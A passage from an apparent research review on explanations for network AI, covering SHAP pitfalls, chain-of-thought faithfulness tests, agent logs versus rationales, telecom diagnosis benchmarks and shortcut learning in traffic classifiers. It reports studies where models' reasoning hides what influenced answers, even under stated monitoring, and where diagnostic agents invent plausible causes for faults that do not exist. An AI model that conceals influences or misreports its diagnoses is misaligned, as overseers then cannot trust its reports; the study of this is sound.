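One published example shows how a language model can misstate what a SHAP score means. The number of spans had a score of −0.0033, and in the baseline text the model concluded that adding spans lowers the predicted error rate. The score only means that this path's number of spans lowered the prediction relative to the average. For the same case, the structured prompt produced the opposite interpretation and advice to use fewer than six spans. Both agree with the physics, since every amplifier adds noise, but the score alone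 doesn't justify them because, as the impossibility results showed, a SHAP score need not reveal which way the output moves when an input changes. An engineer can check whether five spans would lower the predicted error rate by running the prediction model again.

The structured prompt also includes an instruction for the language model to consult the interaction values and revise its conclusion if a feature seems to lower the error rate in a way that contradicts expectations in the field. This will sometimes uncover the real reason for an odd score. But if the prediction model has learned something false, the odd score is evidence of that mistake, and a plausible revision could hide the mistake from the engineer.

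### Whether reasoning text shows what determined the answer

When a language model justifies its own recommendation, the engineer has no scores to compare with the explanation. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers plant hints in prompts to test whether this reasoning shows how the model reached its answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) put 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. He asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, he checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, since reasoning that omits it leaves out part of why the model gave that answer. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged this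 in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of such cases. In a similar 2025 experiment, which Young cites, Yanda Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

These percentages are less certain than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so an engineer who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

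Researchers also disagree about what the hint test measures. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a wrong answer can come with a coherent but misleading justification, but it also considers the existing faithfulness tests unsuitable for such text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Such reasoning would be incomplete rather than false. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes another test, in which an observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. It finds that explanations improve these predictions. This result is compatible with omitted hints, because an explanation may improve predictions in general and still omit the one influence that mattered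 in a particular case.

An agent in a communication network gets most of its information from tools that return measurements, tickets and configuration files, so it matters whether its reasoning discloses the influence of tool results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by placing identical text about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among answers that followed the preference, the reasoning of all 15 models stated the decision to do so less often when the text came through a tool, with gaps from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that their reasoning would be monitored did not reliably close the gap. Political leanings are very different from cell measurements, so the numbers don't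 carry over to networks, but the lower rate of disclosure for tool results is a bad sign for agents that work through tools.

Another approach is to alter the reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes an agent that had to start from the false premise that humans do not cause climate change. Its final answer was almost the same as before, with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1. Ignoring the premise presumably made the answer better, but a reader who assumed that the written steps had led to the conclusion would have been mistaken.

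An operator can't yet look up how a product performs on faithfulness tests. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of these tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI report some but use different methods.

### The log and the rationale

*From Features to Actions* (2026) points out that an explanation of an agent's behaviour has to account for its sequence of actions and tool calls as well as its final text. An action log and a rationale can both help. The log records which commands ran, when, and what the equipment returned. The rationale is a claim about why the agent ran them and reached its conclusion. The log can meet part of operators' demand for proof of agents' behaviour, but only if the platform writes it, because a log written by the agent would itself need checking.

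A log can accurately record what an agent decided and did even when the agent's stated reasoning does not support the decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had agents play poker in a simulator that supplies a correct move for every decision. He tested separately whether an agent's conclusion followed from its reasoning and whether its move matched its conclusion. The inconsistencies were mainly between reasoning and conclusion. In about a third of the interpretable errors of one model, Haiku, the agent estimated its inputs correctly and restated its rule, but then drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule and was almost always too cautious. Comparing the announced move with the move played would not have exposed these errors.

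Suppose customers in cell 12 complain of slow downloads from 18:00, and an agent reports: "Cell 12 is congested. Evening visitors have filled the cell and pushed radio use to 96%. Add a second carrier." (A second carrier is an extra band of radio spectrum.) The real cause is a configuration change at 17:55 that tilted the cell's antenna too far down. Customers now receive a weaker signal, so the cell has to use more of its radio capacity to send each megabit.

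| Claim or omission | 17:50 | 18:10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trouble is in cell 12 | 110 Mbit/s carried | 60 Mbit/s carried | True |
| Radio use has reached 96% | 55% | 96% | True |
| Visitors have filled the cell | 210 users | 208 users | False |
| No mention of signal quality | 15 dB | 3 dB | Decisive evidence missing |

A test that scores only the location would give this report full marks, but an engineer who followed it would pay for a carrier and leave the antenna as it was. If, according to the log, the agent read the throughput and the radio use but never the number of users, the signal quality or the list of configuration changes, the engineer can see that the claim about visitors has no support.

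The log does not show why the agent settled on visitors as the cause, though. Perhaps the ticket contained a note from the previous shift saying "probably the match crowd again". The engineer can delete the note and rerun the agent several times, since its output varies. If the diagnosis usually changes, the note was influencing it, and that influence was missing from the rationale.

### Tests on telecom faults

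A language model can identify a fault correctly but explain it wrongly. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this from OpenRCA 2.0, a cloud software benchmark on which 76.0% of the agents identified a correct faulty service but only 61.5% followed a verified path along which the fault had spread. Some telecom research nevertheless treats accurate answers as a sign of good explanation. *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (2025) reports over 95% accuracy on synthetic 5G faults and suggests that properly trained reasoning models can be "powerful and explainable diagnostic tools".

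Newer telecom benchmarks score the parts of a diagnosis separately. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has 126 diagnosis tasks built from real maintenance cases, using recorded output from several vendors' equipment. It scores whether the agent found the faulty device and component, whether it named the right cause, and how many of the checks that experts considered necessary it carried out. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, got 60 tasks entirely right, while human experts got 102. In 47 of those 60 tasks, the agent had skipped at least one of the experts' checks.

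The scoring is strict because it counts a check only if the agent sends the exact command to the right device. An agent might also reach a sound conclusion from less evidence than the experts wanted. In the 47 cases, therefore, the log does not fully support the diagnosis, but this does not establish that the reasoning was false.

*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) includes 72 cases in which a ticket reports a fault but the network is healthy. An agent called SADE reported a fault in 24% of the runs that produced an answer, a second agent in 16%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 11%. In those runs, the agents correctly disproved the reported symptom but kept looking until they found a harmless condition to present as the cause.

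A language model also graded each agent's reasoning on whether observations supported it, whether the steps followed, and whether it covered the essential points. On the healthy networks, SADE scored highest, with 0.93 out of 1, but it also raised the most false alarms. An operator who chose an agent by its reasoning score could therefore get the most false alarms. The score is an average that includes the runs in which SADE was right, so it does not prove that the false alarms themselves came with good reasoning.

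Neither benchmark tests whether the rationale reflects what determined the agent's answer. *CTBench* counts commands, and *FaulT-Bench* compares the reasoning with the evidence and the known truth about the network. To test faithfulness, researchers would have to alter the tickets or measurements and see whether the diagnosis changes as the rationale implies. *FaulT-Bench* comes close, because it rewrites tickets while keeping the network the same. When Tseng and colleagues removed the addresses and device names from one set of vaguely worded tickets, false alarms rose from 35% to 47%. They did not check whether the agents' reasoning mentioned the wording.

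### Linking each claim to telemetry

Supporters of explanations written by language models can reply that an engineer who has to repair cell 12 needs to know whether the antenna has moved, but doesn't need to know how the model computed its output. If every claim in a report cites a measurement that a person or a program can look up, the report is useful regardless of what produced it.

Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, train a model to write reports of this kind. In their sample case, a test car measures 421 Mbit/s on a stretch of road where throughput should be at least 600, and the model has to choose among seven causes. It first rules out four of them. The car's top speed was 38 km/h, below the limit of 40. The cell had assigned 177 blocks of radio capacity, above the minimum of 160. There had been only one handover,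 and the car was never more than 86 metres from the cell, well under the one kilometre that would suggest the cell was reaching too far. The model then attributes the low throughput to an antenna that points too steeply downwards.

A program could verify all four checks against the recorded data. But the explanation omits two other candidates: interference from a neighbouring cell with a clashing identity number, and a neighbour that offers higher throughput. The recorded identity numbers rule out the first, but the sample doesn't include the neighbours' throughput, which would be needed to rule out the second. A template with a compulsory entry for every candidate would have revealed these omissions, whereas checking each stated claim would not.

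Programs can check more than single measurements. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of cloud faults, tests whether the path along which a fault supposedly spread exists in a map of the system. Lu, Fang and colleagues added two safeguards to diagnostic agents, one that ties the diagnosis to evidence and one that verifies it. The share of faults the agents located correctly rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the set-up. These results come from cloud systems, but telecom operators also have network maps and measurement records.

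The reply therefore works for repairing a single fault, where people can confirm the cause before they act. It does not defend premise 1, because the verified claims are about the network, not the model. If the agent in cell 12 had blamed the antenna and cited the configuration change, the engineer could have fixed the fault even if the agent had copied the idea from a note in the ticket. But the correct report would be a poor reason to let the agent act alone on the next ticket, where the note might be wrong.

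## What explanations reveal about faults and what they cannot repair

According to premise 2, an explanation reveals a model's faults and how to remedy them. The best support comes from traffic classifiers with almost perfect test scores, which researchers explained and found to barely work on other traffic. A classifier can score this well by using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in the network where the model will be used. If the test data come from the same recordings as the training data, the shortcut works there too, so a high score does not rule it out.

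### How Trustee turns a classifier into a tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced Trustee, a tool that produces a decision tree as a surrogate for a whole model. It needs only a data set, normally the training data, and the ability to query the model. It works as follows:

1. Trustee runs the model on the data and replaces the true labels with the model's outputs.
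2. It draws a random sample of these cases, trains a tree on part of the sample and tests the tree on the rest.
3. It collects the cases in which the tree and the model disagree and adds them to the data again, with the model's answers, so that later trees see more of the difficult cases.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and cuts it back to the few branches that handle the most cases.
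5. It repeats all of this several times and outputs the tree that agrees most often with the others.

With the suggested starting values, Trustee trains 50 trees in each of 10 rounds, so the analyst reads one tree out of 500. Trustee's last step guards against unlucky samples. When Jacobs and colleagues ran a single round 50 times on one model, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the rest only about 80% of the time.

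The report that comes with the tree shows how the values of the important inputs are distributed and what happens when the developer removes the most important input and retrains the model. An expert who knows the data and the protocols has to decide whether a rule is a shortcut, because Trustee does not.

### Shortcuts in published models

One of the models separated VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. It read the first 784 bytes of each session, and its developers reported precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases detected) of at least 99.9%. Trustee's decision tree reproduced every decision in the test with only three comparisons, each of a single byte with a threshold.

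The three bytes had nothing to do with VPNs. All the recordings of ordinary traffic included an Ethernet header, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not, so the same position held different information in the two classes. In most VPN sessions, byte 49 gave the transport protocol and was always 6 or 17. In the other sessions, it was part of a machine's hardware address and was nearly always larger than 17.

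Jacobs and colleagues then overwrote the three bytes in the VPN sessions with values typical of ordinary traffic. If the tree had fully described the model, the model would have misclassified every VPN session, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955 because it had learned other shortcuts of the same kind. The score fell to 0.398, with accuracy close to chance, only when the researchers overwrote the first 128 bytes. The tree had exposed a real fault in the data, but despite its perfect fidelity it misidentified the bytes the model needed.

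Something similar happened with a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees. Jacobs and colleagues trained one on CICIDS-2017 to recognise 13 kinds of attack, including Heartbleed, in which an attacker tricks a faulty server into sending back parts of its memory. The full surrogate tree had 899 nodes, too many to read, so they kept the three largest branches. These used a sensible rule, identifying Heartbleed by the server's very long replies. When that input was removed, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well, because the attacker in the recordings had never closed the connection.

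The researchers generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with replies of about the same length as before, but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data. The forest missed all 1,000, although by the first tree's rule it should have caught attacks with replies that long. Someone found the weakness by removing the top input, looking at the next one and going back to the recordings.

A third model, nPrintML, read the headers of a flow's first five packets as 4,480 separate bits and reached an F1 score of 0.999 on attacks from the same data set. Its tree relied on the time-to-live (TTL) value, a counter that the sending computer sets, often to 64 or 128, and each router lowers by one. In the recordings, attacks came from outside the network and normal traffic from inside, so the TTL value revealed which flows were attacks. Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly removed the most prominent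 fields and retrained the model, which still scored 0.990 when only the optional part of the TCP header was left. The original model recognised none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows in traffic from a university campus.

In 2022, Jacobs and colleagues reported that Trustee achieved a fidelity of 0.99 for Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from autoencoders. An autoencoder learns to reproduce normal traffic, and the detector flags whatever it reproduces badly. *IDSForge* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that Trustee's trees disagreed with another autoencoder detector on 40.44% to 53.15% of flows. That comparison gave Trustee only normal flows and the detector's decisions on them, which must have included few alarms to learn from. An analyst therefore has to check the fidelity for each model before reading the tree.

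### Tracing a shortcut to its source

Three of Trustee's developers later attempted repairs. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) presents a platform the team built to collect network traffic from real machines. A researcher describes in a few lines of code what traffic to generate and where. The team used the platform to train detectors of brute-force attacks, in which a program tries one common password after another on a web server. The training traffic came from the campus network of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the test traffic came from three commercial clouds.

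With the first collection, all four types of model scored a perfect 1.0 on campus traffic. Their F1 scores on cloud traffic were much lower:

| Training data | Multilayer perceptron | Gradient boosting | Random forest | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Second collection | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Third collection | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

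Trustee's trees showed that all four models separated attacks from normal traffic almost entirely by whether the TTL value was above 63. The researchers then inspected the campus network and found that, because of its flat structure, nearly all the machines that generated normal traffic had the same TTL value. In the clouds, where TTL values vary, the models misclassified harmless flows as attacks.

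For the second collection, the researchers used a more varied mix of machines, which removed the TTL shortcut but improved the scores only a little. The new trees split the traffic by the TCP window size in the server's first packet, which indicates how much data the server is ready to receive. Beltiukov and colleagues called this another shortcut because they judged that window size should be only weakly related to attacks, though it may carry some information if an attack overloads the server. For the third collection, they changed the attack program to open a new connection for every password and added a larger and more varied set of normal traffic. The trees then relied on packet sizes and how much they varied, which makes sense for a program that repeatedly sends the same request.

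The third collection changed several things, so some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of normal traffic and not from the loss of the window shortcut. Still, both times the tree showed the researchers where to look, and they had to work out the cause from what they knew about the network and the attack program.

Beltiukov and colleagues also ran LIME and SHAP on 100 randomly chosen flows from the first collection. Both methods ranked TTL first in all 100, but the researchers called this evidence "necessary but not sufficient" for concluding that the models had learned a TTL shortcut. LIME and SHAP explain single decisions, whereas a shortcut is a property of the whole model.

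The sample size is a small part of the problem. If TTL had failed to rank first in 3% of all flows, a random sample of 100 would have missed every exception only about 5% of the time. The ranking itself is a larger problem because it doesn't show how much the model uses the other inputs, or that one threshold determines the result in nearly every case. The tree does show this if its fidelity is high. But neither kind of explanation can show that TTL is a bad basis for the decision. The researchers learned that from the layout of the campus and the poor scores in the clouds.

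### The 2025 re-examination

For *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (January 2025), Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues looked for networking papers from 2017 to 2023 that reported great success with machine learning and whose results they could reproduce. They found eight, describing nine models with F1 scores close to 1. Some of the papers were influential, and the one that introduced CICIDS-2017 had 4,209 citations. The researchers called a model credible if it also works in new settings and people understand how it decides and can predict when it will fail. None of the nine met this standard. In every case, they traced the root cause to how the training data had been collected, generated, represented or used.

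The result is less independent than it sounds. Jacobs and colleagues had already examined seven of the nine models in 2022, and six of the note's seven authors had developed Trustee. The note appeared as an editorial without peer review, and its authors describe their search for papers as informal. Jacobs and colleagues had also warned that their few reproducible cases were not representative of the field.

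Later work by another team supports the verdict on one of the two added models, YaTC, which learns general patterns from raw traffic before its developers train it for a task. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested it on VPN traffic. Its F1 score was 78.3% when they divided the flows between training and test data at random. The score fell to 23.2% when they kept all flows started by the same machine in either the training or the test data, so that the model could not raise its score by recognising machines. On a malware data set, the same change lowered the score from 99.1% to 75.2%. They found this by dividing the data more strictly, without needing an explanation method.

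### What a model uses and what causes congestion

An explanation can also mislead an operator when the model has no fault. A feature attribution shows which inputs the model used, but not what causes the network's condition or which setting would improve it. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) states that, in intrusion detection, SHAP and LIME describe associations within a trained model and do not by themselves establish causes. Xiao and colleagues add that machine learning cannot establish causes without prior knowledge or interventions, though an explanation may suggest possible causes for experts to check.

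Mehrnia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks*, describe a setting where the difference matters, an xApp that forecasts each device's delay and reassigns radio capacity before the delay exceeds its limit. Suppose that such a forecast rests on the buffer size, the amount of data waiting at the base station. Interference from a neighbouring cell has just cut the cell's capacity *C* from 60 to 48 Mbit/s, while traffic keeps arriving at a rate *A* of 52 Mbit/s. The buffer *B* and the waiting time of a newly arrived packet follow

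$$\frac{dB}{dt}=A-C,\qquad \text{delay}=\frac{B}{C}.$$

The buffer grows by 4 Mbit every second. After 1.2 seconds it holds 4.8 Mbit, and a new packet has to wait 4.8/48 = 0.1 seconds, or 100 ms. The model correctly forecasts this delay. Its average forecast is 10 ms, and SHAP faithfully attributes nearly all of the 90 ms difference to the buffer.

An engineer who reads it as advice might limit the buffer to 0.96 Mbit.

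| Action | Traffic arriving | Capacity | Delay | Traffic lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 Mbit/s | 48 Mbit/s | 100 ms, growing by 83 ms every second | None until the buffer is full |
| Limit the buffer | 52 Mbit/s | 48 Mbit/s | 20 ms | 4 Mbit/s |
| Restore the capacity | 52 Mbit/s | 60 Mbit/s | Queue gone after 0.6 seconds | None |

Congestion means that *A* exceeds *C*, and the limit on *B* changes neither. The cell now discards about 8% of arriving traffic. The forecast also drops to 20 ms, so an alarm set at 50 ms would stop while customers were still losing data. The limit does shorten the wait, which may help voice calls, and many senders slow down when they detect losses.

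The explanation omits the interference that caused the fault because interference was not one of the model's inputs, and attribution methods can score only those inputs. Interventional Shapley values do not help either, because they measure how the model's output responds to changes in its inputs, while the engineer needs to know what a change to the network would do. Here the two queue equations predict this. Without such equations, an operator would have to test the change in a simulator or in a few cells.

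### Why a clean result proves little

Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that confirming one shortcut proves that a model is untrustworthy, but that finding none doesn't prove that it can be trusted. Beltiukov and colleagues likewise say that they cannot guarantee that their final models are free of hidden biases. When they switched to a different password-guessing program after the third collection, the average F1 score fell to about 0.85 until they retrained the models with examples from both programs.

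An analyst searching for shortcuts sees only the largest branches of the tree, and may miss a rule for a rare attack because Trustee has cut off the branch that contains it. The analyst also has to recognise a shortcut on sight, which even experts can get wrong. A rule about packet sizes looks reasonable even if the sizes are peculiar to one laboratory, and Willinger and colleagues point out that a suspicious rule sometimes turns out to be a legitimate strategy the experts did not know.

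One shortcut can also mask another. Yu and colleagues removed the destination port from the VPN data and retrained a simple classifier, which lost only 0.1 points of F1. But a classifier trained on the port alone lost 48 points once packets from the same flow no longer appeared in both the training and the test data. The port was a strong shortcut, and removing it had little effect because the full classifier could use other fields instead.

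The experiments by Yu and colleagues also show the opposite error, which is to overstate how much a model depends on a feature. YaTC and a similar model lost 11 to 13 points when the researchers set the IP addresses to zero only during testing. Almost all of that loss disappeared when they also trained the models on zeroed addresses. Much of it had come from the unfamiliar input, and the models could do the task nearly as well without the addresses.

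Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, examine the data instead of the model, partly because they consider methods like Trustee limited by the classifier and explanation tool in use. Their framework, BiasSeeker, needs no trained model. It measures how strongly each packet field is associated with the label, corrects for chance, and passes the top fields to an expert. The expert checks whether anything in the protocol would make the field predict the label, and whether the association holds in other data sets.

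However, the ranking can miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of fields. Wang, Xie and colleagues justify it by saying that any field a model exploits must be associated with the label on its own, but the suppressor variables discussed earlier are counterexamples. Suppose two header bits are always equal in VPN traffic and always different in other traffic, and each is 1 half the time in both classes. Neither bit alone is associated with the label, so the ranking would put both at the bottom, even though a model could identify VPN traffic perfectly by comparing them.

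### The case for diagnosis without repair

Supporters of XAI can concede all of this and still defend explanation as a developer's tool for finding faults. A diagnosis is useful even when it can't repair the fault, because without it the developer doesn't know which remedy to try. For example, YaTC's collapse under the stricter division of data shows that something is badly wrong, but the score alone doesn't show which property of the recordings to change.

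In the first round of the netUnicorn experiments, Beltiukov and colleagues tried doubling the training data without changing how they collected it, and the models scored between 0.51 and 0.57 on the cloud traffic. Deleting the TTL input gave scores from 0.55 to 0.87, depending on the model. The two changes to data collection guided by the explanations took about 10 and 20 lines of code, and after both, every model scored above 0.9. The explanatory trees clearly saved guesswork, but it is uncertain how much of the gain came from them, because the comparison doesn't include a team that diversifies its data from the start without looking at any explanation.

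These cases are good evidence for a limited form of the first half of premise 2, that an explanation can reveal some faults to people who know the data well. They do not support the second half, because each remedy came from knowledge of a campus network, an attack program or a file format, none of which was in the explanation.

Operators may also be unable to fix the faults that explanations reveal. The researchers in these studies had the training data and could often generate more. An operator that buys an xApp from an independent supplier can query the model and perhaps extract a tree from it. If the tree exposes a shortcut, the operator can refuse the xApp or send it back, but only someone who controls the training data can collect better data.

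## What explanations cost in time, computing and accuracy

Premise 3 requires an explanation to arrive in time, without using too much computing or reducing accuracy too much. The effect on computing and delay is separate from the effect on accuracy, though papers on networks often treat them as a single trade-off between performance and explainability. Explaining a complex model takes extra computing and time but leaves its accuracy unchanged. If an operator switches to an interpretable model instead, explanations take almost no extra computing or time, but the new model may make worse decisions.

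### Exact Shapley values

The Shapley formula needs a value *v*(*S*) for every group of inputs. If a model has 20 KPIs and the computer takes 10 microseconds per group, the calculation takes

$$2^{20}\times 10\ \mu\text{s}=1{,}048{,}576\times 10\ \mu\text{s}\approx 10.5\ \text{s}.$$

An agent that acts every 250 ms makes about 42 decisions in that time. With 30 KPIs, the calculation would take about three hours.

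These figures assume only one run of the model per group. If the software averages each value over 100 typical cases, the 10.5 seconds become more than 17 minutes. However, the runs are independent, so an operator can divide them among processors. In the ideal case, 42 processors would cut the 10.5 seconds to 250 ms, but the operator would need another 42 for each additional agent.

### What approximations save and what they get wrong

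Sampling avoids evaluating most of the groups. The software reveals the inputs one at a time in a random order, records what each one adds, and averages the results over several orders. With 20 inputs, each order needs 19 evaluations of its own, and all orders share two more, one with no inputs known and one with all inputs known. Sixteen orders therefore take 306 evaluations, or about 3 ms at the same speed.

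The saving comes with a random error. If the orders are independent, the standard error of the score of input *i* is

$$\text{SE}_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt m},$$

where *m* is the number of orders and σ*ᵢ* is the standard deviation of what the input adds from one order to another. If σ*ᵢ* is 10 Mbit/s, 16 orders leave an error of 2.5 Mbit/s. Two KPIs with true scores of 9 and 7 could then easily swap places between one run and the next. Reducing the error to 0.25 takes 1,600 orders and about 0.3 seconds, which is already longer than the agent's cycle.

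Gradient methods are cheap for a different reason. In a neural network, one backward pass gives the output's rate of change with respect to all the inputs at once. Integrated Gradients averages these rates at *k* points on the path from a baseline *x′* to the present case *x*:

$$\phi_i\approx (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\!\left(x'+\frac{j-\frac12}{k}(x-x')\right).$$

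With *k* = 5, integrated gradients takes five passes instead of a million evaluations, but five points can miss a sharp change. Suppose a forecast rises by 50 Mbit/s between 62% and 68% of the way along the path and is flat elsewhere. The five points lie at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, so every gradient and every score is zero. An engineer can notice this error because the scores should add up to 50. More steps will correct it, but the scores will still depend on the baseline. Gradient methods also need access to the model's parameters, which an xApp's supplier may keep secret, and they do not work on decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

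### EXPLORA's graph of actions and their effects

An engineer can also study an agent by recording what happens after each of its actions. *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that does this for DRL agents in xApps. The agents divide a cell's 50 blocks of radio capacity among three slices and choose a scheduling rule for each slice. An autoencoder first compresses 90 measurements (ten readings of three KPIs in each slice) into nine numbers, and the agent receives only those. SHAP can score the nine numbers, but an engineer can't tell what they mean.

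EXPLORA builds a graph in which each distinct action is a node. For example, one action gives 36 blocks to the first slice, 3 to the second and 11 to the third, with a particular scheduling rule for each. Each node stores the throughput, packets sent and buffer sizes recorded within 250 ms of the action, and the tool adds new measurements whenever the agent repeats it. The tool links two nodes when one action follows the other. It then fits a small decision tree to show which KPI changes accompany a new division of capacity, new scheduling rules, both or neither. For an agent optimized mainly for high throughput, the tree showed that throughput tended to fall when the agent changed the division of capacity but kept the scheduling rules.

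EXPLORA took an average of 2.3 seconds to build its graph and produce the explanations. SHAP took 26 hours in experiments with four or more users, which makes EXPLORA about 40,000 times faster. Each experiment lasted 30 minutes, or 7,200 steps of 250 ms, so if SHAP explained every step, it took about 13 seconds per step.

The two tools explain different things, though. SHAP estimates how the agent's inputs affect its choice, while the graph shows what happened in the network after the choice. Some of what happened may have had other causes, and Fiandrino and colleagues attribute a few odd results to fluctuating traffic. The summary produced in 2.3 seconds also covers only past behaviour, so it doesn't show an engineer why the agent is about to act.

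A program can still use the finished graph during operation. When the agent proposes an action, the program looks up the reward that usually followed it. If that reward is lower than the average over the last 10 or 20 steps, the program looks for a better option among the actions that have previously followed the current action. This steering raised the transmission bitrate by 4% at the median and 10% in the tail over the same agents without it. The tests ran on Colosseum, an emulator with real radio hardware, using base-station locations from Rome and artificial traffic. The gains show that a record of past outcomes can improve a controller without anyone understanding why the agent acts as it does.

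### Explanations inside the control loop

In *XAI-on-RAN*, Basaran and Dressler (2025) measured the delay on a working 5G testbed. They put a commercial 5G device on a remote-controlled robot and used an LSTM to forecast its throughput from recent KPIs. The forecaster, the explainer and the base station's signal processing shared one Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre GPU.

| Explanation | Time added by the explainer | Whole cycle | Processor use |
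|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.3 ms | 63% |
| Attention | 0.6 ms | 5.9 ms | 70% |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients, 5 steps | 2.8 ms | 8.1 ms | 73% |
| SHAP, 16 samples | About 15 ms | About 20.4 ms | 86% |

Attention is a set of weights within the forecaster that determine how much it uses each past time step. The SHAP figures are estimates, because Basaran and Dressler timed SHAP outside the live loop. At about 20 ms, it would still fit easily into a 250 ms cycle. But with only 16 samples, its scores varied from run to run, and taking enough samples to stabilize them was too slow to be practical.

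The faithfulness of these fast explanations is less clear. Basaran and Dressler rank Integrated Gradients first, but their results conflict on which method comes last. Attention has the lowest fidelity in the text, but in the paired comparison Integrated Gradients leads SHAP by more (0.41) than it leads attention (0.17), which would put SHAP last. Their measure also treats the scores as slopes of a linear model around the current case, although the impossibility results showed that neither SHAP nor Integrated Gradients reliably gives slopes. The test traffic came in regular bursts, which are easier to forecast than ordinary traffic. A site without an A100 would probably see longer delays.

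Written explanations take extra time because a language model produces them piece by piece. *From Description to Detection* (2025) used a language model to detect a denial-of-service attack in an Open RAN. When the model also explained its answers, the mean classification time rose by about 35%, from 31 to 42 ms. The paper suggests limiting the explanations' length or switching them off.

*CRAFT* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) trains small language models to write their reasoning before they answer. A larger model receives base-station measurements with the correct label and writes reasoning that leads to it. The same model then tries to recover the label from the measurements and the reasoning, and the small models are fine-tuned only on the examples for which it succeeds. In the main test, a model must identify the type of traffic from 16 seconds of data on 17 KPIs, taken from an existing Open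 RAN dataset.

A model with 4 billion parameters reached 83.1% accuracy, against 56.5% for the best alternative that also had to reason first. A smaller model with 2 billion parameters provides a better test of whether reasoning reduces accuracy. It reached 81.0% with reasoning and 77% when trained only on labels and allowed to answer directly. Reasoning therefore did not reduce accuracy here, though its small advantage may have come from longer training, as the reasoning model went through its examples five times and label-only training usually lasted one pass.

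Training with CRAFT used 1.13 kWh on average on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, including the preparation of the examples. This is about 14 times as much as label-only training, but 59% less than the reinforcement-learning alternatives. Gajjar and Shah do not report the finished models' delay or compare them with an ordinary classifier, so an operator cannot tell whether a language model is worth using for this task. Their check also guarantees only that the reasoning contains enough information to recover the label, so reasoning that simply announced the answer could pass.

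### Paying during training

Some methods use explanations before deployment, where delay hardly matters. *ClearNET* (Zilli, Sacco and colleagues, 2025) scores the inputs of models for routing and traffic estimation, keeps the top 10% to 70%, and retrains the models on those alone. It does not use SHAP, partly because of SHAP's long processing time. The method cut training time by up to 50%, and in a congestion-aware routing system it roughly halved the measurement data the network had to collect. Explanations can therefore save more resources than they use. The scores need not be faithful, because retraining directly tests whether the smaller set of inputs is enough.

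*Towards Bridging the FL Performance-Explainability Trade-Off* (2023) builds explanations into federated learning, in which sites train a shared model without pooling their data. While the model learns to allocate capacity to network slices, an explainer scores its inputs, and training uses the scores to adjust the model. In simulations, the resulting model did better than one explained only after training. But that baseline also lacked the new model's constraints, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the explanations.

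### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

The usual case for complex controllers is that simple ones cannot cope with a modern network. Lu and colleagues say that conventional methods, including rules, remain effective under well-defined conditions but can become hard to design and maintain when conditions and objectives keep changing. Fiandrino and colleagues go further in *EXPLORA*, saying that decision trees are not very effective for complex problems such as RAN control. Cynthia Rudin, by contrast, argues that people often assume simple models are less accurate without showing it, and that these models often perform about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful inputs. KPIs are data of this kind, although a controller's task is harder than a single prediction because each action affects later ones.

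The test in *EXPLORA* does not show whether decision trees could run the network well. The paper trained boosted decision trees, an ensemble of many trees, to predict the agent's action from the autoencoder's nine outputs. The trees predicted between 18.74% and 58.52% of actions correctly, depending on the set-up. They imitated the agent badly, but an imperfect copy may still work well. If the agent splits capacity 36/3/11 and the trees choose 35/4/11, that counts as an error, though users might not notice the difference. The trees also never received the original KPIs or controlled the slices.

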